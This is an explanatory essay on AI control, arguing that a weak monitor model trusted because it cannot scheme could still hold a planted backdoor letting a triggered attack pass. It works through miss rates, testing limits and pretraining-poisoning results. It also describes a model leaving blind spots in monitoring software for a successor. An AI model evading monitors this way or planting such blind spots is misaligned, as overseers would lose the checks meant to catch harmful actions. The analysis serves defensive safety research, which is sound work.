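# Why a backdoored weak monitor only needs to miss one attack

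## Why weak models are trusted as monitors, and what a backdoor is

A monitor is a model that reads what another model writes or does and rates how suspicious it is. Developers want monitors because AI agents (models that run commands, edit files and send messages for a user) take far more actions than people can check carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake and the company was testing its own product, but the difference is large.

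But a monitor is also an AI model, so a developer who suspects the agent of hiding its aims has much the same reason to suspect the monitor. One option is to choose a monitor too weak to hide anything. This addresses the risk that the monitor might have plans of its own, but it does much less about a backdoor, which is an automatic response to a particular trigger that somebody else has planted in the model.

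### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The simplest monitor reads an item, such as a proposed command or a block of code, and gives it a suspicion score. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system flags the item, meaning it blocks it or sends it to a person. Otherwise the item passes, and probably nobody looks at it again. Anthropic used a similar scale to review coding sessions that its safety systems had selected. A model graded the harm in each session from 0, for a reversible action inside the user's workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic then compared the sessions that scored 7 or more, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database.

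The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the monitor fails to flag; engineers also call it the false negative rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, then

miss rate = P(*s* < *t*, given an attack)

false alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given a harmless item)

For any one monitor, lowering *t* catches more attacks but also stops more honest work, so a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

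Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures the trade-off between false alarms and misses in a two-stage monitor. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean toward blocking. Any action it blocks goes to the second stage, which reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. This design has no explicit score, but the instruction to lean toward blocking has the same effect as a low threshold.

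A monitor's miss rate depends on the attacks used to test it. The monitor that missed 17% of those 52 cases (each case moves the figure by about two points) missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. A later version missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It also missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built to find its weak spots, but Anthropic warns against treating that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. More generally, any measured miss rate is poor evidence about attacks that differ in kind from everything in the test set.

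### Too weak to scheme

Scheming is a model's deliberate pursuit of hidden goals while it appears to cooperate. A scheming monitor could be worse than no monitor at all, since people would relax behind it. Buck Shlegeris, who credits the original point to Ryan Greenblatt, argued in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* that the only reasonable conservative way to rule scheming out, with the technology of the time, was to test whether a model was capable of it. The argument runs:

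1. Scheming takes situational awareness (knowledge that one is an AI model, and of how people train and check one), planning and concealment.
2. Tests show that this model lacks them.
3. So this model is not scheming.

Trust on this ground is capability-based trust. It is attractive because it doesn't depend on reading the model's motives, which nobody knows how to do reliably, and ability is easier to measure. Shlegeris suggests a multiple-choice quiz, with some questions on how a deceptive AI would best bide its time and others on the model's own circumstances, such as how much of its code a person reads before the code runs. The tester trains the model on part of the quiz and tests it on the rest. A deceptive model might deliberately answer badly, but Shlegeris thinks this would be very hard when the questions have known answers and the tester trains the model to give them.

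The argument also gets stronger as the model gets weaker, which is convenient because weak models need little compute to run on every action an agent takes.

People have disputed both premises. In a comment on Shlegeris's post, one reader objected that some strategies for misbehaving need very little planning, so the capability threshold in the first premise might be lower than it seems. The reply was that a model too weak to answer the quiz would also be unlikely to devise an overall plan by itself, even if it had all the pieces. That seems right for a very weak model, but it is less reassuring for a model near the threshold, and GPT-4 was fairly near it according to the same reply.

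On the second premise, Google DeepMind has published a formal version of the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "safety case", a structured argument supported by evidence. The company claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that its tests show Gemini falls short. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and were not persuaded. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one situation, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish a task without editing a configuration file. The reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini does not reliably show the measured behaviours, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would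 matter in real use.

However, Gemini 2.5 Pro is far stronger than any model people would choose for its weakness. Most of these doubts are smaller for a small model that fails every such test by a wide margin. We can therefore grant both premises for the weak monitor, and it follows that the monitor is not scheming.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a situation. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present.

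Suppose a model translates English into French well, but translates into Italian whenever a sentence contains the word "marmalade". The word is the trigger, and the Italian translation is the payload. A customer who never translates a sentence containing "marmalade" may never discover the backdoor.

Backdoors are usually produced by data poisoning, planting examples in the training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour. In this case, someone added sentence pairs in which the English mentions marmalade and the translation is Italian. Training pushes a model to reproduce the patterns in its examples, so it learns this exception the same way it learns irregular verbs. It can learn this without representing who added the pairs or why.

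Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are not the same. Poisoned data can make a model worse at everything without a trigger, and a developer with clean data can still end up with a backdoor by starting from a model that already has one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, has separate entries for data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning.

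### Someone else's plan

Suppose a developer now gives the translation model Shlegeris's quiz. It fails badly because it has no representation of how people check its output and is very poor at planning. By the argument above, it is not scheming, which is correct, but it will still translate "marmalade" sentences into Italian.

The trouble is that a developer choosing a monitor needs more than the third line of the argument. The developer needs a fourth:

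4. So this model will not let attacks through by anyone's design.

The step from the third line to the fourth assumes that any plan behind the monitor's misses would be the monitor's own. A backdoor breaks that assumption because somebody else made the plan, worked out what had to stay hidden and chose the moment, all before the monitor read its first item. The tests measure whether the model could have done that thinking, but they don't measure the learned reflex that remains in it.

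*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, makes nearly the same distinction. It argues that attackers may be able to plant crude and sophisticated backdoors with technically identical methods, and that the difference is whether the model can scheme by itself on the attacker's behalf. It adds that poisoning the pretraining data (the huge body of text a model first learns from) can instil basic backdoors. Whether this can also instil a sophisticated loyalty is unclear, because that may need more precise changes than such an indirect method allows. If so, capability tests can rule out the backdoors that are hard to plant, but not the easy ones.

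A crude backdoor would be of limited use in most jobs. To do serious damage, an agent may have to carry out a long run of competent steps, which a weak model cannot do. A monitor's payload, however, can be a single low score on a single item. Giving that score takes no new skill, because the monitor already gives low scores, correctly, to nearly everything.

Barrett and colleagues make a related point with an example from ordinary engineering. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The crash was neither planned nor stealthy, and the reviewers attribute it to access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls. They are writing about powerful models under human oversight and do not discuss planted triggers in monitors, but a monitor's "pass" is clearly a privileged pathway too.

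A low miss rate in testing doesn't rule out a backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in the test attacks, a backdoored monitor can score as well as a clean one. Even when the backdoor causes a miss in use, the log may show only a dangerous item with a low score, as it would for an ordinary mistake.

Shlegeris never claimed the fourth line. When a reader argued that a model can be misaligned without being able to think about its own alignment, he answered that such cases might well be a problem, but that they pose risk by somewhat different mechanisms and people should think about them separately. Another reader observed that models trained on human writing could pick up deceptive habits from it without being clever enough to invent them, which is the same gap without an attacker. In this argument "trusted" means "not scheming", and it is a mistake to read it as "safe to rely on".

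### Who might plant one

The easiest position for an attacker to take is that of an outsider who publishes text. Language models learn from vast amounts of public internet text, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can create it. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor can be small.

An insider is better placed than an outsider to poison the training data. Most of the data that developers use in the later stages of training come from private sources that outsiders cannot easily reach, and according to *AI Integrity*, these data probably get less rigorous vetting than the pretraining text. An employee or contractor who handles them could tamper with them directly, without relying on a web crawler to pick up poisoned text.

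Whoever supplies the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, could also plant a backdoor. Few developers would train a small monitor from scratch when they can download one and adapt it. Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning among supply-chain attacks, and in a conference presentation Vassilev warned that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". This matters for capability-based trust because the small, cheap models that are weak enough to be trusted are often open models supplied by someone else.

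The last candidate is another AI system. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, lists a misaligned AI among the possible attackers, along with outside actors, insiders and combinations of them. Barrett and colleagues describe a related route, in which a model that helps to write a company's monitoring software leaves blind spots for a more capable successor to use. They rate its plausibility as low to moderate, and rising. The developer chose the weak model as a monitor because the strong one might be scheming, but a strong model that had influenced the weak one's training data could supply all the planning that the weak one lacks.

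There is still disagreement about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that tampering with a model's development has not been shown to be feasible in practice, and that some researchers expect ordinary security measures to suffice. However, that doubt covers hidden objectives as well as backdoors, and there is at least one case of a crude backdoor. *AI Integrity* cites a person known as Pliny the Liberator, who backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories. Forethought believes that poisoning attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, but one of its scenarios includes a hidden password that takes over the monitoring models that might otherwise have reported the attack.

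## A worked example of one missed attack

A hypothetical company has a coding agent that takes 1,000,000 actions a year, and a small monitor reviews each action before it runs. The monitor misses 5% of attacks. Exactly one of the year's actions is a real attack, a command that would publish the company's source code. These numbers are invented, though 5% is close to the miss rate of Anthropic's monitor on synthetic attempts to send data out.

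The attack has a 5% chance of passing an honest monitor, meaning one that nobody has tampered with. If the monitor has a backdoor and the attacker includes the trigger in the command, the chance rises to nearly 100%. The other 999,999 actions don't contain the trigger, so both monitors give the same verdicts on them. The backdoor therefore makes the leak about twenty times as likely by changing one verdict in a million.

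Nobody would notice one missing flag in the company's records. At the 0.4% false alarm rate of Anthropic's monitor, the company would get about 4,000 false alarms a year, and that total could easily change by 60 from one year to the next by chance alone.

Computer security has known a version of this problem for a long time. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about twenty of which come from two break-ins. He was mainly worried about false alarms. Even a detector that caught every break-in would be right only about 2% of the time if it also raised 100 false alarms a day, and he expected that by then nobody would bother to respond. But he also worked out how often the *absence* of an alarm is correct. In the terms of this example, Bayes' rule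 (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

P(harmless | no flag) = P(harmless) × P(no flag | harmless) ÷ [P(harmless) × P(no flag | harmless) + P(attack) × miss rate]

The miss rate appears only once, multiplied by the one-in-a-million probability that an action is an attack, so it has little effect on the result. When the honest monitor passes an action, the action is harmless 99.999995% of the time. For a monitor that passes every attack, the figure is 99.9999%. This didn't concern Axelsson, who was asking whether people could rely on the absence of an alarm. It is less comforting for someone worried about a backdoor, because a monitor could let every attack through and still be right almost every time it passes an action.

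### Why the payload is so small

What happens after the review depends on whether the score falls above or below the threshold, so the payload has to supply only one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. In Anthropic's two-stage monitor, the first answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), and a wrong "no" there ends the review.

The monitor needs no plan or new skill to answer "safe", because an honest monitor already passes more than 99 in every 100 actions. The poisoned training only has to teach it one more occasion to give that verdict. The verdict also leaves very little to inspect. If the monitor had to explain each verdict, the payload would have to be larger, because an explanation that described a data leak and then concluded "safe" would look odd to a reader. But a company that passes nearly a million actions a year is unlikely to read many of the explanations.

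Suppose the backdoored model instead had to write a program to copy the source code out, that the program is 200 tokens long, and that any wrong token breaks it. If the model gets each token right 99% of the time, the whole program works with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A monitor only has to give the planted verdict, so if it does that 99% of the time, it succeeds 99% of the time. The calculation is crude, because many different programs would do the job and mistakes tend to come in clusters, but it shows why a model's incompetence can protect people from a payload that has to write working code and not from one that only has to give a verdict.

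There is some experimental evidence on this point, and it is mixed. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test ways of finding triggers. Some had to label a harmful message "safe", in one word, whenever the trigger was present. Others had to write out an answer to a harmful request that they would normally refuse. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters (weights), the most successful backdoors of each kind had attack success rates of 100% for the one-word task and 38% for the answer-writing task. In the largest, with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 96% and 40%.

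In the models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, however, the order was reversed. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the one-word answer on only 15% of triggered inputs but wrote the harmful answer on 82%. Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which backdoors would work. The 4-billion-parameter model's perfect score on the one-word task means little, because its verdict was unreliable on altered inputs in general.

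The comparison doesn't test difficulty alone. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the small models may have failed to write the answers because of that training and not because the answers were long. When the payload was only a negative tone in an otherwise ordinary answer, the two smallest models produced it 83% and 85% of the time, even though those answers were much longer than one word. So length alone doesn't seem to make a payload hard. It may matter more how different the payload is from what the model already does, and a monitor already gives "safe" verdicts.

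### What 2,000 tests can show

Before using the monitor, the company tests it on 2,000 attacks, none of which contains the trigger. The honest monitor misses about 100 of them. The backdoored monitor also misses about 100, and they are the same 100 if the poisoning changed nothing else.

Testing wouldn't help much even if a few of the test attacks happened to contain the trigger. Suppose one of the 2,000 does. The backdoored monitor may then miss 101 attacks, but the count for an honest monitor has a standard deviation of about 10, so 101 is an ordinary result. To raise the count by two standard deviations, which might make someone look more closely, about 20 of the test attacks, or 1%, would have to contain a trigger that nobody at the company has heard of.

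*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same weakness with a bank. The bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans, then checks the model on a sample of ordinary applications. A dishonest firm could have built the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, always secures approval, and could then sell that change to customers. As with the monitor, the backdoor's payload is one bit, because it only has to turn a refusal into an approval. Random checks are a good way to measure the model's accuracy, but they will not find the altered applications because these are so rare.

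One might think that the trouble lies in the 5% miss rate, and that a better monitor would leave a backdoor nowhere to hide. So suppose the monitor does far better and misses none of the 2,000 attacks. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation called the rule of three. If the true miss rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

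(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is approximately e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 2,000 tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero doesn't show that a treatment doesn't cause a suspected harm, and recommends reporting the 3/*n* limit instead. The rule works there because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later, and none of the later patients is trying to have a side effect that the trial missed.

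An attacker who knows the trigger is trying to make their attack an exception. The 0.15% is an upper limit on the average miss rate over attacks like those in the test. If one such attack in a million contains the trigger, and the monitor misses every one that does, the backdoor adds only 0.0001% to that average. So the company can be right that its monitor misses fewer than 0.15% of attacks, even if the monitor is certain to miss the next one because it contains the trigger.

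More random testing would be a very slow way to find the backdoor. If one in a million attacks contained the trigger, the company would need about 3,000,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including at least one attack with the trigger. If the monitor had its original 5% miss rate, those tests would also produce about 150,000 ordinary misses alongside the planted one.

Anderson and Needham's essay *Programming Satan's Computer* describes the general problem in cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers identify their users. These protocols may involve only two to five messages, yet people kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham argued that this happened because a hostile opponent can interfere with the messages, so the designer is in effect working with a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible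 moment". The average reliability of such a computer is a poor guide to how it will behave.

A tester can also stop sampling at random and search for the trigger. How well this works depends partly on how the backdoor was planted. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered version differs from the original. Their construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. The proof covers testers who can query the model but can't look inside it.

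An attacker who can only poison data has less power than that. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training on the poisoned data is itself a way to learn to recognise the trigger, because it uses examples with and without the trigger to produce a model that can tell them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and get a model that recognises the trigger just as well. A trigger too hard for the defender to learn this way would also have been too hard for the poisoned model. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule behind the trigger was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

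This helps defenders of small monitors, since a backdoor in one may well arrive through poisoned data. But the defender needs labelled examples, and Kaneko states that having the model's weights doesn't provide them. At the invented company, only one triggered command arrives all year, and nobody has labelled it.

### After the leak

Suppose the source code appears on a public website, and the company traces the leak to a command the monitor let through. Should the company conclude that the monitor has a backdoor?

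Say that before the leak the company put the probability of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000. A backdoored monitor would pass the triggered command almost every time, while an honest one would pass it 5% of the time, so the miss is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times as likely if there is a backdoor. This number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

odds before the leak: 1 to 999

odds after the leak: 20 to 999

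probability of a backdoor: 20 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 2%

Suppose 1,000 companies each have their own monitor and each face one attack, and only one of the monitors has a backdoor. About 50 of the other monitors miss their attack, and so does the backdoored one. An investigator who visits every company whose monitor missed an attack will find one backdoor and about 50 ordinary mistakes.

Even 2% is a high estimate, because it assumes that an attacker facing a backdoored monitor always knows the trigger. If the attacker had only a 50% chance of knowing it, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 10 and the probability to about 1%.

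How strongly one miss suggests a backdoor depends on how often honest monitors miss attacks. One miss would raise the probability of a backdoor to only about 0.6% if honest monitors missed 17% of attacks, but to about 17% if they missed 0.5%. A drawback of choosing monitors for their weakness is therefore that their ordinary mistakes make a planted one harder to detect.

Repeated misses would soon reveal the backdoor. With the original numbers, a second triggered miss would raise the probability that the monitor is backdoored to about 29%, and a third would raise it to about 89%, if an honest monitor's misses are independent. But an attacker who wants to get only one command through doesn't need a second miss.

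The person who planted the backdoor can therefore plausibly say that the monitor made a mistake. Thomas and Francillon study this kind of deniability in ordinary software in *Backdoors*. They define a backdoor as having a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and a privileged state that the payload leads to. The company's monitor has all four parts if we count a command running without a person having seen it as the privileged state. A backdoor differs from an accidental flaw in that the developer intended it. With open software, an analyst can sometimes use the recorded history of code changes to establish whether a flaw was intended.

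An investigator would probably have to look for the poisoned examples in the training data, because a trained model has no line of code for passing this command. Hughes and colleagues assume that an auditor won't have those data, because the attacker may have deleted them or somebody else may have trained the model.

### Harm that takes more than one action

So far the attack has consisted of one command, and some serious harm does take only one action. For example, Anthropic says its monitor stopped an attempt inside the company to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site, and a request for a cloud role with full administrative control when the task needed only read access to billing. Wrongly approving an action like these even once could be enough to cause serious harm.

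Other attacks need several steps. Suppose that the agent must find a password, use it to open a database and then send the contents out, and that the monitor reviews each step separately. If the honest monitor's misses are independent, all three steps pass with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. The backdoored monitor passes all three almost every time, but only if the trigger is present at each review. If the trigger is present at only one of the three, the other two reviews are as good as an honest monitor's, and the attack as a whole passes 1 time in 400. Separate reviews are therefore worth having even when the monitor has a backdoor. They are worth less if the monitor rereads the whole session at every step, because a trigger that appeared once would then be present each time.

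But independence is a strong assumption, and it makes the honest monitor look more reliable than it is. Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. Bellovin (2016) points out in his lecture notes that the mistakes are correlated, partly because the teams work from the same faulty specification and partly because different people misunderstand the same things. Three reviews by one monitor have even more in common than three programs by different teams.

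Misses might cluster if the monitor misreads what the user has consented to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own monitor, the monitor correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some work, and the monitor treated this as consent to an action that could overwrite other people's changes. A user's message stays in the session, so a monitor that misreads it at the first step may well misread it again at the second. If each miss raised the chance of missing the next step to 50%, all three steps would pass 1.25% of the time, a hundred times as often as in the independent calculation. If one misreading settled all three verdicts, the figure would be 5%, and checking three steps would catch the attack no more often than checking one.

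Slow, cumulative harm is harder for the attacker. Suppose an attacker copies a database out in 300 small pieces. The honest monitor would flag about 285 of them, and in practice the copying would end much sooner, since Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval after three blocks in a row. A backdoor helps, but it has to work 300 times. If it works on 99% of triggered inputs, the chance of getting all 300 pieces through unflagged is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The log would also contain 300 copies of the trigger, which are the kind of examples that Kaneko's defender lacks.

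For a low score to do damage, a person or a capable AI agent also has to produce a harmful action that works and get the trigger into the text that the monitor reads. In a year without such an attacker, the backdoored monitor protects the company as well as the one without the backdoor. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger still fails 95% of the time.

On the invented numbers, then, the backdoor isn't the company's main problem. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor, and assuming the worst about what the attacker knows, the overall chance that the attack passes is

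0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 5.1%

which is hardly more than the 5% from ordinary mistakes alone. The company would gain far more by halving its ordinary miss rate than by removing every possibility of a backdoor. The two risks become equal only when the probability of a backdoor reaches about 1 in 21.

The real balance is probably less favourable than this. Someone who has planted a trigger is more likely than most people to attack. Companies also often use the same model. If 1,000 companies shared one monitor without a backdoor and each faced one attack, about 50 attacks would get through. If the monitor had a backdoor and the attackers knew the trigger, nearly all 1,000 would.

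## The 2025 pretraining study on whether small models resist poisoning

In the worked example, the monitor already had a backdoor, but somebody has to plant it first, and that might be hard to do in a small model. A model too weak to plan a deception might also be too weak to learn a rare exception from a few documents among millions. If so, choosing a weak monitor would protect a developer from backdoors, though not for the reason Shlegeris gave.

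Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on a range of models, the largest more than 20 times the size of the smallest. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their experiments on poisoning during pretraining were the largest yet when they published in October 2025.

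### Seventy-two poisoned models

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They usually trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given computing budget. This was 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. Because training involves some chance, they ran each combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

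They took the payload from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). The model writes gibberish when the trigger is present and writes normally otherwise. Researchers can measure this during pretraining or as soon as it ends. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study, since someone must first train the model to refuse them.

To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are hard to predict. If a text has *N* tokens, and a model gives them the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

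perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of 1%. The team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of any model's training data. The perplexity figures in this table are approximate and come from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

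| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model did show a little resistance. With 250 documents, its backdoor appeared about three-quarters of the way through training, while the others' appeared around the middle. Its perplexity also rose only about half as much, although a rise of 240 is more than enough to indicate gibberish. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

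The smallest model also seems to have needed slightly more poison. Its backdoor started working after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, compared with 100 to 125 for the two largest models. A dose of perhaps 150 documents might therefore work on the 13-billion-parameter model and fail on the 600-million-parameter one, though the team didn't test any doses between 100 and 250. But an attacker who can place 150 documents can probably place 250, so a developer shouldn't count on this difference.

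### Why the count matters more than the share

UK AISI points out that earlier work had assumed an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% in most of their experiments. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, whereas 0.1% of the training data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of average length.

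In runs on half and twice the usual amount of text, the backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents at both model sizes, however much clean text the model had read in between. These runs are the most direct test of the assumption, which seems natural because one expects a large amount of clean text to dilute the poison. They change the amount of clean text by a factor of four while keeping the model the same size.

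A likely explanation is that the clean text has nothing to do with the trigger. The translation model described earlier switches to Italian when it meets the word "marmalade". Another million sentences about trains and the weather would not teach it how to translate "marmalade", so they would do little to undo what it learned from the poisoned pairs. The poisoned share would matter much more if the clean text included many sentences containing "marmalade" with correct French translations, because these would compete with the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for any dilution.

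The result was alarming mainly for large models, which people had thought were protected by the size of their training data. Small models never had that protection, because even if an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, that would be only about 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model. A small model could then resist poisoning only if it were unable to learn the exception, but the 600-million-parameter model learned it from 250 documents.

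Across this range, then, being small gave a model no real protection against a simple trigger and a simple payload. The study doesn't show much more than that. The trigger was a fixed phrase, and a weak model may find other kinds harder to recognise. The payload was gibberish, which is about the easiest kind because a model needs no skill to produce it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. A planted "safe" verdict is probably closer in difficulty to gibberish than to insecure code. But none of the 72 models had to give one, and the one-word verdicts that Hughes and colleagues planted worked well at some model sizes and badly at others.

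Anthropic also argues that the number of documents needed is a smaller obstacle for an attacker than getting any chosen text into a particular company's training data, a step the experiment skipped.

### Other payloads, and triggers that are nearly right

A model that writes gibberish has broken down altogether, whereas a backdoored monitor has to keep working and give one particular wrong answer. To test whether the count still matters most when the payload is more controlled, Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German.

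To save computing, the team resumed training from a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved partway through its training, instead of training these models from scratch. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and little on their share of the data. But the attack took more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps, perhaps because the model then had fewer separate steps in which to learn from them.

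They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved early, midway and near the end of training. All three had a high attack success rate after four fully poisoned batches, although the last copy had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only in that it barely changes with the amount of clean data, and it can change a great deal with the payload and the training method.

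The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) into an assistant or some other product. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German payload, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the curves the team fitted to these results, the number needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but they warn that many other curves would fit about as well.

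None of these extra experiments compared small models with large ones, so the study's evidence that small models are no safer comes entirely from tests of the gibberish payload.

The extra experiments measured how exactly a trigger has to match. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. Low near-trigger accuracy would help a tester looking for a backdoor, because a rough guess at the trigger would sometimes set off the payload.

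It was usually high, which makes the tester's job harder. One of the Llama models learned from 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful request that had no trigger and 93% of those with a wrong trigger that resembled the real one, but it complied with 96% of those with the real trigger. A tester could notice the 7% of cases where a wrong trigger worked, but only after guessing something very close to the real trigger.

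In Pythia, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat just after the poisoning, then recovered to nearly 100% as the model continued training on clean text. The extra training therefore made the backdoor more exact and removed a clue that a tester might have used. If a monitor's backdoor were this exact, the company in the worked example could test attacks that closely resembled the triggered one and still see ordinary scores.

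### How clean training wears a backdoor down

When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, in most cases for at least 1,700 more steps, the response to the real trigger also weakened, but slowly. In one experiment, the decline in the attack success rate was roughly logarithmic. A logarithmic decline is as large between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so each extra day of clean training does less to remove the backdoor.

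The speed of the decline also varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. Backdoors that looked equally strong at first weakened at different rates, and the team had too few cases to say why. Clean data could have a much larger effect in fine-tuning, where about 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero when all the poisoned examples came first.

Training aimed at the payload itself worked much faster. The team treated answering in German as a stand-in for bad behaviour, and imitated safety training by training the models on German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 of these examples, and to nearly zero for Pythia after 2,000. The examples contained only these questions and answers, so a developer could use this method without knowing the trigger.

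### Whether a backdoor survives training as a monitor

A developer who turns a base model into a monitor may be doing something similar without meaning to. The model trains on many attacks, each labeled "unsafe", which works directly against a backdoor that makes it call attacks safe. It is unknown whether this training is enough to overcome the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained no monitors, and they say they have not assessed how likely their pretraining backdoors are to survive realistic later training.

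The direct test would be to poison a base model's pretraining data, train the model intensively as a monitor on clean data, and compare its miss rate on the same attacks with and without the trigger. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The most similar experiments have had mixed results.

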